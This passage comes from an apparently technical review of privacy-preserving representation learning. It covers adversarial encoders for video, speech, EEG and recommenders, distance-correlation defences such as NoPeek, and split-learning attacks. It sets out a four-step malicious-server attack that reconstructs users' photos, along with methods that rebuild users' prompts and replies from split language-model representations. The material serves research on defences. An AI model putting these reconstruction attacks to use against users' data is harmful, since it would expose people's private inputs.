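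On UCF101, a collection of YouTube videos showing 101 kinds of action, the version with eight restarted adversaries lowered cMAP from 45.5% to 34.5% and action accuracy from 69.3% to 66.4%. Wu and colleagues write that they can cut cMAP by 7 points without losing accuracy, but in their detailed results every adversarial version that cuts cMAP by at least that much loses at least 1.8 points of accuracy.

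They also labelled 515 videos with both actions and private attributes. On these videos, cMAP fell only from 77.3% to about 70%. Gender was harder to hide than faces because clothing, body shape and hairstyle also reveal it. Forty volunteers who looked at 30 of the altered videos could identify few of the private attributes, so human inspection can make a video look much safer than it is. The volunteers also named only 58% of the actions correctly, compared with 96% in the original videos.

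### Hiding what two frames share

Labelling private attributes in video is slow, and an encoder trained to hide some attributes may leave others exposed. Dave, Chen and Shah avoid these labels in *SPAct* (2022). Two frames of the same video usually show the same person, clothes and room, so they replace the adversary with a network trained to match frames from the same video. They train the encoder to make this matching fail while keeping actions recognisable to an action recogniser.

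For a frame a, another frame a′ from the same video, and frames b from the other videos in the batch, the matching network minimises

−ln [ s(a, a′) / (s(a, a′) + Σ s(a, b)) ]

where s is a positive score that rises with the similarity of the network's representations of two frames. The loss is near zero when a′ is by far the closest match. With eight videos and two frames from each, it is ln 15 = 2.7 if every frame looks equally similar. The encoder tries to raise this loss, and training alternates between the encoder and the other two networks.

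The matching network has to keep training alongside the encoder. When Dave and colleagues held it fixed, newly trained attackers' cMAP fell only from 64.4% to 62.2%. Training it with the encoder lowered cMAP to 57.4% and barely changed action accuracy on UCF101, which was 62.0% compared with 62.3% without protection. Using an adversary trained with attribute labels instead lowered attackers' cMAP slightly further, to 55.3%, at the same action accuracy.

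SPAct was better than the labelled adversary at hiding attributes that the adversary had not been trained to hide. In one test, the adversary was trained to hide the scene, such as a tennis court, and new attackers then tried to detect objects, such as a racket. Their cMAP was 11.9% without protection, 6.4% with the labelled adversary and 1.4% with SPAct. Both methods lowered the action-recognition score by about a tenth.

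### Stronger video models have more to lose

An action recogniser with 62% accuracy may not use much of the detail that the encoder destroys. In *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025), Fioresi, Dave and Shah retested SPAct with a stronger network. Accuracy on UCF101 fell by 14.5 points, from 90.3% to 75.8%, compared with a loss of 0.3 points with the weaker network, while cMAP fell by about as much as before. The loss was larger probably partly because the stronger network had been trained on ordinary video, which looks very different from the altered frames.

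Their own method trains a small network to edit the features that a large pretrained encoder produces for each clip, leaving the video and the encoder unchanged. As in SPAct, the training makes it hard to match two frames of the same video. The method repeats each frame to form a motionless clip, because the encoder takes video as input. A consistency penalty keeps the edited features close to the originals so that they remain useful for other tasks.

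With the same network as in the retest, this lowered cMAP from 63.6% to 41.1% and UCF101 accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, the attackers in this test also saw motionless clips, the very kind of input from which the method learns to remove information. On real clips, the result was much weaker:

| Dataset | Action accuracy before and after | Attacker's cMAP before and after | Random guessing, cMAP |
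|---|---|---|---|
| VP-HMDB51 | 72.6%, 72.1% | 76.4%, 70.5% | 58.3% |
| VP-UCF101 | 96.8%, 96.8% | 75.9%, 69.6% | 58.7% |

The edit removed only about a third of the attacker's advantage over random guessing. An attacker who knew the editing network could do better by searching for original features that would produce the edited ones. This raised cMAP to 73.7% and 72.6%, restoring more than 80% of the original advantage. Fioresi and colleagues call such an attacker typically unrealistic, but a provider that built the encoder would know the editing network.

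They also tested gait, which can identify a person by how they walk. Gait recognition fell from 69.7% to 53.5% with the consistency penalty and to 26.7% without it. But without the penalty, the score for finding when actions occur in long videos, a task left out of training, fell from 60.8% to 3.8%. Actions and gait both consist of motion, so it is hard to hide gait and keep the features useful for any later action task.

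### Two figures that need correcting

*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 papers, reports much larger changes for video. It states that Wu and colleagues cut cMAP from about 0.9 to 0.3, with an action accuracy of 84%, compared with 98% without protection. None of Wu and colleagues' experiments shows this. Their highest unprotected action accuracy was 88.8%, and cMAP fell by at most 11 points among their adversarial versions. The review is also inconsistent, since another passage has accuracy falling from 84% to about 70%.

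For differential privacy, Ul Amin and colleagues give an action accuracy of 76% at ε = 5 and about 45% at ε = 1. The original study, *Differentially Private Video Activity Recognition* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2023), reports 80.9% on UCF101 at ε = 5. The 76 is the improvement, in percentage points, over the 4.9% from ordinary private training from scratch. The study's tables of video results cover ε = 5 and ε = 10, but not ε = 1.

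Like the gradient noise tested on the census data, Luo and colleagues' method protects people in the training data, not new users. It limits how much each example can change the model's weights, then adds noise. Video models usually learn from short clips, so protecting each clip separately would not protect the whole video. Luo and colleagues instead average the weight changes from several clips of a video before limiting them, which lets the model learn more from each video for the same ε.

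They also start from a model trained on public videos and adjust only 110,000 of its 36 million weights, because noise lowers accuracy more when it affects more weights. Adjusting all 36 million gave 29.2% accuracy at ε = 5. An ε of 5 still allows one video to make an outcome up to e^5 (about 150) times as likely.

The review's survey of test methods is more useful, although its errors are a reason for some caution. According to the survey, fewer than 15% of the papers check results on another dataset, and under 10% test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

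### Speakers the adversary has never heard

In speech recognition, a phone can send an encoded recording to a server that turns it into text. Different people can say the same words, so in principle it should be possible to hide the speaker's voice without losing much accuracy.

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, trained a speech encoder against an adversary trained to identify the speaker. They tested the encoder on closed-set identification, which means picking the speaker from a fixed list. They also tested it on verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, who need not have been in the training data. Adversarial training greatly reduced identification accuracy but did not reduce verification accuracy.

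The two results are compatible because an encoder can make the speakers on the adversary's list hard to tell apart without removing what makes a new person's recordings resemble each other. Verification matters more for most users, since a company that can link recordings could collect everything a person has said to the service and identify all of it from one recording with a name attached. Hamm also tested speaker hiding only on a fixed list, so those results don't show whether a company could link recordings of new speakers.

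### Three attributes in brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Wearable devices often send a short summary of the signal instead of the recording. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy examine such summaries in *NeuroPriv* (2026), using data from 36 people. Each summary has 17 numbers that measure the strength of different frequency bands, the ratios between them and differences between parts of the head.

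The task was to tell whether someone was resting or doing mental arithmetic while hiding their gender, age group and identity. The encoder takes 153 inputs, the 17 numbers and the product of every pair, and is trained with gradient reversal against one adversary for each hidden attribute. Gomasta and colleagues then trained three outside attackers on the finished representation: a support vector machine, a random forest and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives the best attacker's balanced accuracy.

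| Target | Original summary | NeuroPriv | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic (task) | 78.8% | 78.1% | 50% |
| Gender | 85.8% | 56.3% | 50% |
| Age group | 78.9% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Which of 36 people | 69.2% | 20.6% | 2.8% |

The original summary of the brain signals revealed a person's gender more reliably than whether they were resting or doing arithmetic. NeuroPriv removed between 70% and 83% of the attackers' advantage over random guessing and lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point. Everyone in the study did both tasks, so the task label reveals nothing about who they are, and in theory the loss in accuracy can be small. However, an attacker could still identify the right person seven times as often as by guessing, and the study did not test verification of new people.

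The results also seem to depend heavily on how the data were divided. When Gomasta and colleagues used a different division to test simpler defences, the original summary gave only 60.8% accuracy on the task and 32.2% on age, slightly below random guessing. In the main test, the attackers may have predicted age partly by recognising people whose ages were in the training data.

In the second division, adding noise reduced identification from 71.8% to 59.4% and barely changed task accuracy, but the attackers' accuracy at predicting age rose from 32.2% to 41.5%. Random noise cannot add information about age, so the rise must come from chance or from how the attackers were trained. With so few people, differences of several points between methods may also be due to chance.

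### Gender and age in film recommendations

A recommender represents each user's taste as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training the model across users' own devices keeps their viewing histories on those devices, but an attacker who obtains a user's embedding could infer the user's gender or age from it. Film choices are related to both, so hiding gender and age would probably make some recommendations worse.

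Li and colleagues tested FedAU2, their adversarial training method for this setting, on three recommendation models. Their attacker knew the gender or age of 20% of users and tried to infer it for the rest. To measure utility, they held back the last film each user rated and checked where the model ranked it. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the film comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it is outside the top ten. The table shows the results on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million film ratings.

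| Model | Hidden attribute | NDCG@10 before and after | Attacker's balanced accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNCF | Gender | 0.390, 0.352 | 70.3%, 51.4% |
| FedNCF | Age, three groups | 0.390, 0.360 | 59.3%, 36.7% |
| FedVAE | Gender | 0.417, 0.399 | 72.0%, 55.4% |
| FedVAE | Age, three groups | 0.417, 0.402 | 61.8%, 33.5% |
| FedRAP | Gender | 0.238, 0.244 | 70.9%, 62.8% |
| FedRAP | Age, three groups | 0.238, 0.246 | 55.4%, 40.0% |

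For the first two models, ranking quality fell by about 4% to 10% and the attacker's accuracy came close to random guessing. FedRAP's rankings improved slightly, but much more information about the attributes remained. On average across all datasets and models, FedAU2 lowered ranking quality by 4.5%, while a differential privacy method lowered it by 20% and hid the attributes less well.

Some of the low attack scores may reflect a weak attacker. For age in FedVAE, the attacker's F1 score was only 0.18. F1 combines how many of the attacker's guesses for a group are right with how many of the group's members it finds. An attacker that put everyone in the same age group would have a balanced accuracy of 33.3% and an average F1 of about 0.17, almost the same as the reported results. The embeddings may contain no information about age, or the attacker may have failed to learn. Li and colleagues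 used only one kind of attacker, a small network much like the training adversary, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

The gradients that devices send during training can reveal S because of how they are computed. For each possible value of S, the gradient in the adversary's last layer equals that layer's inputs multiplied by

predicted probability − true label

where the true label is 1 for the user's actual value and 0 for the others. The difference is negative only for the actual value, so a server that receives the gradients can often read it from their signs. FedAU2 multiplies the inputs by random factors, many of them negative, which hides this pattern. In FedVAE, it reduced a gradient attack's accuracy on gender from about 90% to 58%. Without this step, adversarial training would have exposed gender to the server more accurately than the unprotected embeddings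 exposed it to the other attacker.

### What explains the differences?

The task label Y was nearly unrelated to the hidden attribute S for both pairs of actors and brain signals, so the relation between Y and S does not explain why the loss was 6.6 points for the former and less than one point for the latter. It may explain some of the loss in recommendations, where taste differs by gender and age, but the models there also differed greatly from one another.

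Hiding more attributes did not consistently reduce accuracy more, either. NeuroPriv lost less accuracy hiding three attributes than Wu and colleagues did hiding one. But NeuroPriv's three attributes overlap. Identity determines gender and age, so an encoder that hid identity perfectly would also hide the other two. SPAct tried to remove everything that a video's frames share, and lost no more accuracy than a method whose adversary targeted a list of named attributes.

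Changing the test had a larger effect. A stronger action recogniser raised SPAct's loss from 0.3 to 14.5 points, and attackers who saw real clips found far more sensitive information than those who saw motionless ones. Comparing losses across fields is therefore a poor guide to which kind of data is hardest to protect.

A better way to measure the effect of the relation between Y and S is to vary it while keeping the model, method and attackers the same, as the erasure experiments on tweets did. None of the studies of video, speech, brain signals or recommendations included a comparable test.

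## Does decorrelating a representation from its input prevent reconstruction?

Someone who sends data to a server may want to hide the whole input, not just one attribute. For example, a patient may not want a company to read any of their message to a medical chatbot. Decorrelation methods penalise dependence between the representation Z and the input X, and do not require a specified sensitive attribute. On images, they make reconstruction harder for a simple attacker, but a low correlation does not guarantee that reconstruction is impossible. The penalty also fails if a malicious server controls the encoder's training.

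### Why the penalty cannot reach zero

An encoder can sometimes hide a sensitive attribute completely without losing accuracy when the attribute is unrelated to the task. The input X is always related to the task, because everything the representation Z contains about the label Y comes from X. If Z were independent of X, the server could learn nothing from Z about whether the person is smiling.

How much Z must depend on the input varies widely by task. Z needs only about 0.7 bits of information about a photo to predict a balanced smile label with 95% accuracy, so in theory a smile detector could work well and leave almost nothing to reconstruct. A language model needs a representation that keeps much more information about the prompt, because changing a single word, such as the name of a drug, can change the correct answer.

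### NoPeek

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, penalise the distance correlation between Z and X, which compares the distances between inputs with the distances between their representations. Training minimises

α1 × DCOR(X, Z) + α2 × cross-entropy(Y, predicted Y)

so the ratio α1/α2 plays the role of the penalty weight λ.

NoPeek is designed for split learning, in which a device and a server jointly train a network, with the first layers on the device and the rest on the server. In each round, the device sends the representation Z to the server, which finishes the computation and returns a gradient that the device uses to update its layers. The device can compute the distance correlation by itself because it has both the input X and Z.

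Early in training, the penalty has not yet taken effect, so the first representations could expose the data. NoPeek therefore starts with a stage that runs entirely on the device. It iteratively searches for a representation whose distance correlation is high with the labels and low with the inputs. The device contacts the server only after this stage, which is no longer needed once training is finished.

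To test NoPeek, Vepakomma and colleagues simulated an attacker who has some images and their representations. They trained a decoder, a network that reconstructs images from their representations, on 90% of the validation images and tested it on the other 10%. On photos from UTKFace, where the task was to predict age, race and gender, NoPeek lowered the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22. Most of the reconstructed faces were unidentifiable and looked much like the average face in the dataset. NoPeek reached an accuracy of 82%, while adding enough uniform noise to prevent reconstruction left accuracy at chance.

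The experiment doesn't show how much each further reduction in correlation lowers accuracy. Vepakomma and colleagues say that accuracy fell by much less than the distance correlation did, but they plot reconstruction error for only a few weights and do not report the accuracy at each one. They also acknowledge that a better decoder might exist. In a test on small images of objects and animals, the decoder reconstructed images poorly even without NoPeek, so its failure with NoPeek is weak evidence of protection.

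### Heart signals

In an earlier study, *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving Training?*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) used distance correlation to measure leakage but did not train their network to reduce that correlation. They trained a split network to sort heartbeat recordings, which can reveal illness and even identify a person, into five types. The network was 98.9% accurate, the same as without splitting.

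The device's last layer produced 16 channels, each a filtered version of the recording. With two layers on the device, the most revealing channels had a distance correlation of 0.89 with the original signal, and some visibly followed the shape of the heartbeat. With eight layers, the highest value was still 0.69. Other channels resembled the signal far less, but this offers little protection because the server receives all 16 and can use the most revealing ones.

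Abuadbba and colleagues also added noise for differential privacy. At ε = 1, the noise hid the signal in every channel, but accuracy fell to 50%. They judged leakage from plots and similarity scores rather than by training a decoder, although a channel that looks like the heartbeat can reveal it without a decoder.

The 0.89 for heartbeats isn't comparable with the 0.22 for faces. Abuadbba and colleagues compared a recording with its own representation, point by point in time, and averaged the results over 10,000 recordings. NoPeek compares distances between different people's photos.

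### A low correlation can hide a complete leak

Distance correlation summarises a whole population, so it can be low even if the representation reveals some people's inputs exactly. Suppose the input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The encoder sends X unchanged for one person in fifteen, chosen at random, and sends 0 for everyone else. The server then receives X for those people, yet the distance correlation is 0.22, the same as NoPeek's on faces.

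An encoder can have a low distance correlation between its inputs and outputs and still expose every input. For example, it could give each possible photo its own randomly chosen code. Similar photos would be no more likely than different ones to get similar codes, so the distance correlation would be close to zero. But anyone with a table matching codes to photos could look up the original photo.

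A neural network can learn something similar. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) trained an encoder and a decoder on celebrity photos to minimise both distance correlation and reconstruction error. The distance correlation fell as low as it did when they trained an encoder to minimise distance correlation alone, yet the decoder could still rebuild the photos. NoPeek's encoders may leak less, since they weren't trained to help a decoder, but a low distance correlation doesn't rule out reconstruction, so they still need to be tested with an attack.

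A high distance correlation can also mislead. If all the photos in a batch are equally far apart, and so are all the representations, the usual estimate is exactly 1, even if the representations are unrelated to the photos. High-dimensional data come close to having equal distances in small batches, so the estimate depends on batch size as well as leakage.

### A bad reconstruction can still reveal an attribute

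A decoder trained to minimise squared error produces the average of all the images that fit a given representation Z. If Z revealed only a person's gender, the decoder would output either the average of the men's faces or the average of the women's. Either would be a poor likeness of the person, with large pixel errors, but would still reveal their gender.

The task in the UTKFace experiment was to predict age, race and gender, so the representation had to reveal them. The unidentifiable faces in the reconstructions therefore show only that the exact photo was hard to recover.

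Vepakomma and colleagues also tried penalising the distance correlation between Z and a chosen attribute such as race. They judged the result by how badly the decoder rebuilt the faces, which is the wrong test for hiding an attribute. Training a new attacker to predict that attribute from Z would have directly measured how much Z still revealed about it.

### When a malicious server controls the training

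NoPeek assumes an honest-but-curious server, and Vepakomma and colleagues explicitly leave malicious training out of scope. In split learning, however, the device updates its encoder with gradients sent by the server and cannot check that they come from the agreed task.

The attack by Pasquini and colleagues exploits this. The server needs a collection of public data of the same kind as the user's, such as other people's faces. It doesn't need to know the design or weights of the user's encoder. The attack has four steps:

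1. The server trains its own encoder and decoder on the public photos, so that the decoder can rebuild a photo from that encoder's output.
2. It trains a discriminator, a classifier that tells the user's representations apart from those of its own encoder.
3. Instead of the task's gradient, it sends the device a gradient that makes the two kinds of representation harder to tell apart.
4. Once they match, it applies its decoder to the user's representations.

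The attack accurately reconstructed handwritten digits, clothing images and celebrity faces. Giving the device more layers, up to the deepest of four splits, made little difference to the final reconstructions. The attack worked on celebrity photos even when the server's public photos came from UTKFace, which has a much wider range of ages and ethnicities. When the server had no examples of one digit, it could still reconstruct that digit from what it had learned about the others.

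To recover only one attribute, a server can replace the decoder with a classifier. The user's encoder then learns to make that attribute easy to read. In tests on face photos, the classifier identified gender with over 90% accuracy.

A distance correlation penalty fails to stop the attack because the device controls only one of the two terms in the loss. On the digits, a penalty weight of 100 had no effect on reconstruction. Weights approaching 10,000 prevented it but would also have made an honest task nearly impossible to learn. The server could then restore the attack by multiplying its own loss by 25. It could also choose a target representation that has a low distance correlation and is still easy to decode, like the one Pasquini and colleagues built for celebrity photos.

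The device could limit the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also slow honest training. Detecting the attack is hard too, because the device cannot run the server's layers to check how well the full network performs, and the server can train a second network on the real task to produce convincing results.

### When the encoder is already fixed

The attack works by changing the encoder, so a device that uses a finished encoder and accepts no updates is safe from it, although Pasquini and colleagues did not test this. Devices in ordinary split inference fit this description because they only send representations and receive answers.

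But in split inference, the provider usually trained the encoder. A dishonest provider could have built the leak into it, much as Malekzadeh and colleagues did with their smile detectors. It could even supply an encoder with a low distance correlation and keep the matching decoder. A user who checked only the correlation would conclude that the encoder was safe.

If the user trusts whoever trained the encoder, only passive attacks remain. Pasquini and colleagues write that decorrelation seems to offer reasonable security against those. That may be true for small images and simple decoders, but these studies have not tested it under demanding conditions.

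### Rebuilding prompts sent to language models

Reconstruction is a more serious problem for text, because an attacker who recovers most of the words can usually understand the message. Several studies from 2026 measure reconstruction for language models split between a user's device and a server.

The attack by Fan, Wang and colleagues recovered more than 90% of the tokens in users' prompts on average. It took about 40 seconds to rebuild a 100-token prompt on one consumer graphics card, with the first five blocks of the model on the device and a copy of their weights on the server.

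Reconstruction is harder for a server that doesn't know the device's weights. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, trained a small decoder on about 880 pairs of representations and tokens from a model with 7 billion parameters. The decoder correctly identified 59% of new tokens when the device ran the first two layers and 35% when it ran the first eight. Always guessing the most common tokens would be correct about 3–5% of the time. The test set had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about ten percentage points between runs.

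Cunningham calls these figures a lower bound because the decoder decoded each token without using the surrounding words. Anyone can also get the weights of a public model, so the device's layers stay secret only if the user has changed them. Cunningham suggests fine-tuning them privately but did not test whether this helps.

The model's reply can leak as well as the prompt. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) studied models whose first and last layers are on the user's side, so the server receives neither the typed prompt nor the finished reply. The server had the original weights of those layers but not the user's fine-tuned versions.

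The attack makes a first guess at the reply by feeding the server's output into the original last layers, and a first guess at the prompt using a small network trained on 50 examples. It then refines both guesses a section at a time until they produce representations like the ones the server received. Across three models and three datasets, the rebuilt text scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

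### Noise, sparsity and calibrated perturbation

The simplest defences add random noise to Z or sparsify it by setting its smallest numbers to zero. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared these with their own method, PriPert, which chooses the numbers to set to zero by using gradients to estimate which changes to Z would most disrupt a reconstruction.

The table shows their results for general questions put to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. GPT-4o, another language model, graded the answers from 0 to 4.

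| Defence | Correct tokens in the rebuilt prompt | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Noise, variance 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Sparsification, 50% set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| Sparsification, 70% set to zero | 69.6% | 1.84 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 70% set to zero | 18.0% | 2.63 |

Random noise either left the prompt readable or ruined the answer. PriPert protected the prompt much better than ordinary sparsification and also produced better answers. With half the representation's values set to zero, it lowered the share of prompt tokens correctly reconstructed by 56 percentage points more than ordinary sparsification did.

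PriPert's answers still lost a lot of content. With half the numbers set to zero, they scored 3.82 for style but only 1.48 for completeness, so the average overstates their usefulness. Another small model, Falcon3-1B, did much worse at the same setting, with an average quality of 1.19 and 58.5% of tokens correct. Medical questions were also harder to protect. Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because specialised terms have few close neighbours that an attacker could confuse them with.

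PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for the simpler defences. A phone would presumably take longer.

Fan, Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that a large enough perturbation prevents an attacker from identifying a token by picking the one nearest to the reconstruction. Their proof shows that the reconstruction error exceeds half the distance to the closest other token, which does not guarantee this. If the true token is at 0 and the only other one is at 1, a reconstruction at −0.6 has an error greater than 0.5 but is still nearest to the true token. The evidence for PriPert is therefore experimental, and an attacker who trained a decoder on its outputs might recover more.

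### Has anyone tested decorrelation on language models?

None of these three studies of language models tests a distance correlation penalty. The most similar method is a penalty on mutual information, which Gu and colleagues tested alone and as part of a larger defence called ADMI. They pass Z through a small network that adds random noise and learns how much to add. The penalty limits the information Z carries about the prompt, while the task loss preserves what the model needs to answer. ADMI also trains the last layers to differ from their original versions, which makes the reply harder to guess.

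The table shows the range of attack scores over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Defence | BLEU score of the rebuilt text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80–0.99 |
| Noise for differential privacy | 0.32–0.85 |
| Sparsification | 0.44–0.76 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.01–0.29 |
| ADMI | 0.00–0.27 |

On finance questions, the mutual information penalty lowered the answer score by 6–9%, and ADMI lowered it by 2–8%. But on general instructions, both lowered the smallest model's score by about 30%.

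These results suggest that penalising dependence on the whole input can work for text, at least against a server that doesn't know the user's layers. A server that did know them might recover much more. ADMI's main training phase also exchanges gradients with the server, which Pasquini and colleagues exploited in their attack. Gu and colleagues assume that the server is honest but curious, so they did not test such an attack.

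Distance correlation may not do as well. Fan, Wang and colleagues rely on a 2025 proof by Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues that language models almost always give different prompts different representations. The mutual information penalty blurs those differences with noise. A distance correlation penalty only rearranges the representations, so different prompts would probably still get different ones, and a server that knew the encoder could search for the prompt that matched.
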